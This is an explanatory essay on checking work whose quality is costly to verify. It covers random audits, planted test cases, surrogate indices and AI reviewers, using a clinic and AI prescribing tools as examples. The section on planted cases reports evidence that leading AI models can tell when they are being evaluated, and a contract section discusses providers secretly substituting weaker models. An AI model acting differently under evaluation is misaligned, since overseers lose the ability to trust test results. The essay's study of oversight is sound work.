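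During the first stage, a physician can stop a bad prescription before the patient uses it. If the system makes a visible mistake with 3% of patients, the chance of seeing at least one among the first 100 is 95%, but for a mistake that affects one patient in 1,000, it is only about 10%.

That chance rises to about 39% by the 500th patient. Because physicians now review decisions afterwards, they may find a mistake only after the patient has started the treatment. They can still change the prescription and have the company correct the system. The second stage is therefore better suited to mistakes that are uncommon and cause little harm in a few days, which is probably true of most mistakes with a skin cream.

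The weekly sample can reveal problems that develop later, for example if a software update makes the system worse or different kinds of patients start using it. It is less useful for rare mistakes. Suppose the system makes one serious mistake in the 1,000 prescriptions it writes each week, and physicians check 100 of them. They will catch one mistake in ten, so finding the first will take ten weeks on average.

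All three stages depend on the information that physicians see. If the system never asks whether a patient is pregnant, a physician may approve a cream that doctors advise against in pregnancy. Severe acne can also be a sign of a hormonal disorder, and some patients are deeply unhappy about their skin, but a physician who reads only the system's record will learn about these problems only if the system asked or the patient mentioned them. If physicians review only prescriptions, they also won't see the patients whom the system wrongly turned away.

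## What can an overseer do about outcomes that are costly to check?

An overseer who can't check all the work properly can run a *deep audit*, in which experts thoroughly examine a small random sample. This gives the best available estimate of how many failures the easier checks miss. Some other remedies help where an audit is weak, for example when harm takes years to appear. Others give people less reason to neglect what nobody measures.

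### Examining a random sample

Suppose 10,000 pieces of work pass the easy check. Experts examine 300 of them, picked at random, and find 12 failures. The estimated hidden failure rate is 12/300, or 4%. By chance, the sample may contain too many or too few failures, so the 95% interval runs from roughly 2% to 7%. The easy check therefore probably missed 200 to 700 failures among the 10,000.

The width of this interval depends almost entirely on the sample size, which is 300 here. An overseer with a million pieces of work would get nearly the same interval by sampling 300 of them. Experts would have to examine roughly 1,500 pieces to narrow the interval to about 3% to 5%.

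The sample has to be random because other ways of choosing cases catch some kinds of failure more than others. An overseer who follows up complaints will find patients who know that something went wrong, but will miss the depressed patient with back pain, who went home fairly pleased. The sample also has to include work that looks good, since that is where hidden failures are. Comparing totals can't replace examining cases. *Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2025) shows that an AI system's advice can match every average the overseer knows and still pick the wrong patients for treatment.

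In the clinic, a deep audit would mean interviewing 300 patients within a few days of their visits. At 45 minutes each, that takes 225 hours, or about six weeks of one clinician's time. Reading 300 records would take much less time but wouldn't reveal questions that should have been asked and weren't. If the experts recognise only half of the failures they review, the true failure rate is 8%, double the rate they measure, and a larger sample won't fix this error.

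It also matters who the experts are. Penda Health, the clinic network in Nairobi, had its own quality team review 100 randomly selected cases from an early version of AI Consult. The team found no unsafe advice in the 99 cases it could assess, Korom and colleagues report. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* describes a panel of physicians who reviewed 1,469 records from 16 Kenyan clinics in 2024, probably in the same network and using the same tool. The panel judged the AI's advice actively harmful in 115 encounters, or 7.8%.

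If 7.8% of the advice had been harmful by the team's own standards, a random sample of 99 cases would have had only about a 1 in 3,000 chance of containing no harmful advice, so luck is a poor explanation for the difference. The two groups may have defined harm differently, or the tool may have changed, but the quality team was also judging a tool its own organisation had built. An overseer who wants a trustworthy audit should use outsiders, or at least have them re-examine some of the cases.

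Even a good audit finds only 12 of the roughly 400 failures, and the other patients still need help. An audit is also a poor way to find rare failures. If one piece of work in 1,000 fails, a sample of 300 has a 74% chance of containing no failures. If the 300 cases come from 30 doctors, ten cases each are far too few to show which doctors are careless. An audit is better for deciding what to change across the clinic.

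### When a second check is worth its cost

The overseer can also use cheap information to decide where to send the experts. An expert check is worth paying for when

cost of the check < chance of a failure × share of failures the expert catches × loss avoided by catching one.

Suppose 4% of 10,000 doctor visits contain a failure, experts catch every failure in the visits they check, and each catch avoids a loss of $1,000. A check is then worth $40 on average, so an overseer who pays $50 per check loses money by checking every visit. But if the 2,000 shortest visits contain 240 of the 400 failures, a check is worth $120 in that group and $20 in the rest. The experts should therefore check all the shortest visits and only a random sample of the others. Without that sample, the overseer wouldn't notice if doctors made their visits slightly longer but neglected the same things as before.

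In *Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation*, Saig, Garbuz and colleagues (2026) build this choice into a contract. A customer buys answers from an AI provider but can't see whether the provider used its best model or a cheaper one. After a cheap first check, the customer may pay for a more accurate one, and the provider's payment depends on the results.

They calculated the best contract for two sets of real benchmark data. In one, the first check was whether an answer was longer than 250 characters, and the second was a human comparison with a reference answer. The best contract paid $0.03 for long answers without a second check. It sent short answers to the second check and paid $0.47 for those that beat the reference. This left the customer 14% better off than the best contract that couldn't vary the checking. Length was informative because the cheapest model tended to write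 longer answers than the most expensive one. A provider could presumably tell the cheap model to be brief, which would make the first check much less useful.

The other example used coding tasks, where two automatic tests ran first and eight more could be run at extra cost. When that cost was low, the best policy was to run the extra tests on code that had passed both of the first tests. When it was higher, it was better to run them on code that had failed both, and when it was higher still, not to run them at all. So extra scrutiny of work that looks good can be worthwhile, but only if the cost is low enough.

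Random inspections can also discourage neglect. Suppose a provider saves $5 on a job by using a weaker model, whose work passes the first check but would fail an inspection. If the job pays $50 and the provider forfeits the full payment after a failed inspection, inspecting 10% of jobs cancels that saving on average. At $20 an inspection, this costs the customer $2 per job. If inspectors recognise only half of the bad work, the customer has to inspect 20% of jobs and pay $4 per job.

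In theory, the customer could spend almost nothing on inspection by inspecting extremely rarely and promising an enormous payment whenever the inspected work was good. No real customer could promise that much, so Saig and colleagues also study contracts in which an inspection can only reduce the payment. They also show that the cost of inspection can wipe out the gain from a job. If good work is worth $2 to the customer, costs the provider $1 and costs $1 to verify, the customer gains nothing by ordering it.

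All these contracts are theoretical, and nobody has reported how real providers would respond to them. The theory also assumes that the provider knowingly chooses how good the work will be, so it fits a company that secretly substitutes a cheaper model better than a doctor who doesn't realise what she is leaving out. An inspection may help the doctor mainly by showing her what she missed.

### Planting cases

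When failures are rare, experts auditing a random sample spend most of their time on good work. An overseer can avoid this by planting as many difficult cases as the test requires, without waiting for harm to appear. For example, actors posing as depressed patients have shown how much doctors' treatment of the same illness depends on what the patient asks for.

In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and had AI systems review them. The best system found 71, the worst found 30, and the systems together found 93. The seven errors that no system found were all omissions. In one paper, Litvak had removed a statement that the researchers had reported all their measures and exclusions. A careful reviewer would ask about the missing statement, because researchers who try many measures can report only the ones that worked.

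Litvak's first errors were so easy to find that the systems quickly reached the top of the scale, so he made them harder, partly by deleting text instead of inserting mistakes. A score of 71 therefore depends heavily on how subtle the planted errors are, and nobody knows how closely they resemble the errors in ordinary papers. An overseer can use planted cases to compare reviewers or to check whether one is improving, but not to find out how many real failures get through.

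Tests with actors posing as patients also find only the kinds of failure the overseer thought of. If nobody at the clinic realises that some patients can't afford their inhalers, no actor will play such a patient. A random audit can reveal problems the clinic missed. If the 12 failures in the sample include two patients who couldn't afford their medicine, the clinic can add that problem to its next script.

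Planted cases lose their value when the people or systems being tested recognise them. A doctor who suspects that a patient is an actor may be unusually thorough for that visit. Issues in Science and Technology's *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap* reports evidence that leading AI models can detect that they are being evaluated. Test questions also leak into training data, so overseers need a steady supply of new cases, ideally ones that look just like ordinary work.

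### Following up and predicting late outcomes

When an outcome takes time to appear, an overseer can wait and check it later. If the clinic contacts a random sample of patients a year after their visits, it will learn how many are well. To find out whether longer visits helped, it also needs a comparison, which it could get by randomly assigning some patients to ten-minute visits and others to fifteen-minute visits. But the clinic could keep a bad schedule for a year before finding out, and it won't be able to reach some patients.

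Economists can get an earlier answer with a *surrogate index*, which combines several early measurements into a prediction of the late outcome. Suppose that two weeks after the visit, patients who had fifteen minutes score 2 points better on a sleep questionnaire than patients who had shorter visits, and work one more day a month. In older records, each point better on the questionnaire goes with a 1.5-percentage-point higher chance of being well a year later, and each extra day of work with a 2-percentage-point higher chance. The index predicts that longer visits will raise the share of patients who are well a year later by 2 × 1.5 + 1 × 2, or 5 percentage points.

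Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, set out three assumptions behind this method:

- The patients who got longer visits are otherwise comparable to those who didn't, which random assignment ensures.
- Longer visits affect later health only through the early measurements, here sleep and work.
- The link between the early measurements and later health is the same for these patients as in the older records.

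The second assumption, *surrogacy*, is the hardest to defend. If doctors use the extra five minutes to find early cancers, the patients may sleep no better two weeks later, and the index won't include the benefit. If they prescribe addictive sleeping pills instead, the index will include the better sleep but not the addiction.

Athey and colleagues tested the method on a job-training programme at four sites in California, where people had been followed for nine years. They set aside the long-term results from one site, Riverside, and used the other three to learn how early employment relates to later employment. With six quarters of data, their estimate came close to the programme's actual long-term effect on employment, and its standard error was 35% smaller than that of the estimate from the long-term results. This is encouraging, but early employment resembles later employment much more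 closely than two weeks of good sleep resembles recovery from depression.

*When Do Surrogate Metrics Work?* (2026) warns that effects that bypass the early measurements are common, and that the available data often can't reveal them. A safer approach is to follow a random subset of people to the end and use their real outcomes to correct the prediction. The resulting estimate is less precise, but it relies less on the assumption that the early measurements capture the whole effect.

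Online platforms have more experience with such predictions than anyone else, because they run thousands of short experiments a year but care about long-term results. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) collected the views of 26 experts, most of them from industry. The experts agreed that a change that looks good in the short run rarely proves harmful in the long run. In 200 Netflix experiments, the decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months 95% of the time.

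The exceptions are worrying because many involve quality. Facebook switched off some of its quality controls for a random group of users. Removing the controls against clickbait and pages built to show advertisements had the biggest effect. After a month, these users were more active than others by most measures, but after two years they were less active. Continued use, the platforms' long-term goal, is also only a proxy for whether the service benefits people. Sigerson and colleagues conclude that nothing replaces a well-run long-term experiment.

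An index can also stop working once it becomes a target. If the health payer rewards clinics for patients' sleep scores after two weeks, prescribing sleeping pills becomes profitable, and the link between sleep and recovery no longer holds. The risk is smaller when the people whose behaviour the index measures gain nothing by changing that behaviour. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) used an index to decide how to treat customers and later compared its estimates with actual revenue over 18 months; the two were indistinguishable from the second month on. An overseer should therefore use an index to choose between policies and avoid paying people by it. Either way, someone should keep measuring the late outcome in a sample to check that the link still holds.

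### Changing the rewards, the measures or the time

Based on the multitask model, an overseer could pay less for the part of the work that is easy to measure. This costs almost nothing, but the overseer knows no more than before, and it works only if people have some other reason to do the rest of the work.

Adding measures helps only when the new ones cover something the old ones left out. The clinic manager already has four figures, and none of them shows whether anyone asked about mood. *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap* recommends keeping different measures separate, because a single combined score can rise while one of its parts gets worse. It also proposes that every major evaluation scheme expire unless someone shows it still works. Warning signs include scores that bunch together at the top, or that keep rising while real results don't. The proposals are sensible, but the article reports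 no trial of them. Measures also take time to collect. Five new boxes that take a minute each would use half of a ten-minute visit.

Lengthening visits from ten minutes to fifteen would directly reduce the rush, but it would take 50% more of the doctor's time per patient. Studies of clinics that run late suggest that doctors would record more problems in longer visits, but no trial has shown how much more depression they would find. They could also spend the extra minutes on whatever the manager counts.

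Asking patients won't settle whether a visit was long enough, because they can tell whether they felt rushed but not whether the doctor needed more time. In the trial by Agweyu and colleagues, visits lasted a median of 11 minutes, and 95% of the patients surveyed said the length was "just right". Yet the earlier study at the same network found treatment errors in more than half of visits without the AI tool.

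### Checking steps and collecting reports

A process measure records whether someone took a particular step, such as asking about mood. It is available immediately, it can show that a step was missed, and the step is clearly one doctor's responsibility. It can also help with rare harms. Pressure on the spinal nerves is rare, but doctors can check for it in every patient with back pain, and the manager can count how often they do.

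People may complete a form without doing the work it is meant to record. When British medical practices were paid to ask patients two questions about mood, they recorded screening for about 86% of the targeted patients but made few extra diagnoses. An overseer can reduce this problem by getting the information from someone other than the person being judged. Calling 50 patients to find out whether anyone asked how they were feeling would take an afternoon or two. But patients can't judge whether the doctor asked well, so the clinic would still need to occasionally record a visit or use an actor posing as a patient.

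Some AI developers similarly reward a model's intermediate steps as well as its final answer. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) notes that the evidence for this approach comes mainly from mathematics and programming. An expert can often identify the wrong line in a proof, but the fault in a research plan may be a question the model never considered, so that no single step is clearly the mistake.

Incident reporting covers all the work, takes few resources and can reveal a rare failure that nobody thought to look for. The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents. But someone first has to notice the harm, connect it with the decision that caused it and be willing to report it. When a clinic misses a patient's depression, usually nobody notices the harm. Staff may also keep quiet about their own mistakes, especially if they could be punished for them,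 so a clinic may have few reports because it is safe or because its staff are afraid to report.

An audit can show how incomplete the reports are. If staff had reported one of the 12 failures that the experts found, the reporting rate would be about 8%. With so few cases, the true rate could be anywhere from almost zero to nearly 40%, but even at 40% most failures would go unreported. Because reports can miss so many failures, it is only mildly reassuring that Korom and colleagues found no patient safety report in which AI Consult's advice had actively caused harm.

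### Using AI to help with the checking

AI reviewers could make it affordable to examine thousands of cases instead of 300. In Litvak's test, the best system, GPT-5.5, cost about 30 cents per paper. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) reports that the best single model found 71.6% of the planted errors and all the models together found 83.3%.

The review is cheap, but checking its comments takes a lot of expert time. GPT-5.5 made 512 comments on the ten papers, or about 51 per paper, and only about seven per paper pointed to planted errors. Many of the others may have been correct, since the original papers had flaws too, but Litvak didn't check them. At five minutes per comment, an expert would need more than four hours for each paper.

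In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026), 45 scientists spent 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms that human and AI reviewers had made of papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. On a combined measure of whether criticisms were correct, important and well supported, GPT-5.2 scored 60.0%, compared with 48.2% for each paper's top-rated human reviewer. The AI reviewers could make at most five points about each paper, while the humans made almost nine on average, so the humans may have included more minor ones. Still, about a quarter of the AI reviewers' criticisms raised issues that no human had mentioned.

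Pairs of AI reviewers overlapped in 21% of their criticisms, compared with 3% for pairs of humans, so a second AI reviewer will usually add less than a second person. The AI reviewers also lost track of material in long papers and often didn't know the conventions of specialised fields.

### When the reviewer shares the mistake

If an AI reviewer approves another model's work, either the work is right or both models are wrong in the same way. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, call the second case false agreement. If the two models accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, then the share of false claims that both accept is

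false agreement = p₁ × p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂)).

Suppose each model accepts 20% of false claims and the correlation between their errors, ρ, is 0.36. Then 9.8% of false claims pass both models. If an equally accurate model from a different family replaces the reviewer and ρ falls to 0.26, that share drops to 8.2%. If ρ stays at 0.36 but the new reviewer accepts only 10% of false claims, it drops to 6.3%.

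The experiments on 15 models with publicly available weights support the same conclusion. With one method of reading the models' internal activity, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but lowered false agreement only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another method, false agreement was slightly higher between families. The models judged simple claims, and leading models may behave differently on long pieces of work. But an overseer shouldn't choose a less accurate reviewer just because another company made it.

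An overseer can detect some shared errors without an expert. If both models accept that 61 is smaller than 72 and also that 61 is larger than 72, both have made a mistake. But a model that consistently accepts the false claim and rejects the true one passes this test. Two models would also pass if they both accepted that a back-pain visit was complete and rejected the claim that something was missing, even if something was missing.

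### What people do with AI advice

A person who makes the final decision can catch some of these errors but may also accept bad advice. In the Kenyan physicians' review, 67 of the 115 harmful recommendations appeared in the clinicians' final notes, although clinicians changed nothing in 62% of all encounters. The AI's advice also completely removed a risk from the notes in 118 encounters, but these counts don't show whether the prevented harms were as serious as the added ones.

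In the later trial, by contrast, experts rated about 92% of 1,000 red-alert responses as safe and appropriate, and about 4% as unsafe or inappropriate. But clinicians fully followed the advice in only about 20% of cases and ignored it in 23%. The tool's AI costs were only four cents per patient, so the main difficulty is getting people to consider its advice carefully.

Debate is one attempt to help people judge questions outside their expertise. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked people to choose between a true and a false statement about an unfamiliar technology, before and after reading a debate in which two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 defended opposite sides. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. A single AI adviser arguing for one answer did not improve accuracy, but the researchers had assigned it the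 false answer half the time, so this doesn't show that an honest adviser is useless.

A coin toss would be right 50% of the time, so judges who read the debates still made many mistakes. When weaker AI models did the judging, accuracy rose from 85% to 90% for GPT-5.2 but appeared to fall for Claude Sonnet 4. In the clinic, a debate about whether a visit was good enough would help only if one side noticed that nobody had asked about mood.

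### Choosing between the remedies

The table shows which difficulties each remedy can help with. "Partly" means the remedy helps only under conditions discussed above, such as a random comparison for follow-up or an omission that somebody thought to list.

| Remedy | Rarity | Delay | Attribution | Expertise | Omission |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep audit of a random sample | No | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes, if experts repeat part of the work |
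| Second check on selected work | Partly | No | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Planted cases | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Long follow-up | No | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Surrogate index | No | Yes | Partly | No | Partly |
| Weaker rewards or more time | No | No | No | No | Partly |
| Several separate measures | No | Partly | No | No | Partly |
| Process measures | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly |
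| Incident reports | Partly | Partly | No | No | No |
| AI reviewers | Partly | No | Partly | Partly | Partly |

Omission is the hardest problem to address, and only the audit does so without someone first guessing what might be missing. A clinic that can afford one remedy should usually start with an audit and use the findings to choose the next. If most of the 12 failures come from very short visits, it should lengthen them. If they occur in visits of every length and mostly involve missed depression, it would do better to train doctors to ask about mood and send in actors posing as patients to check whether they do.
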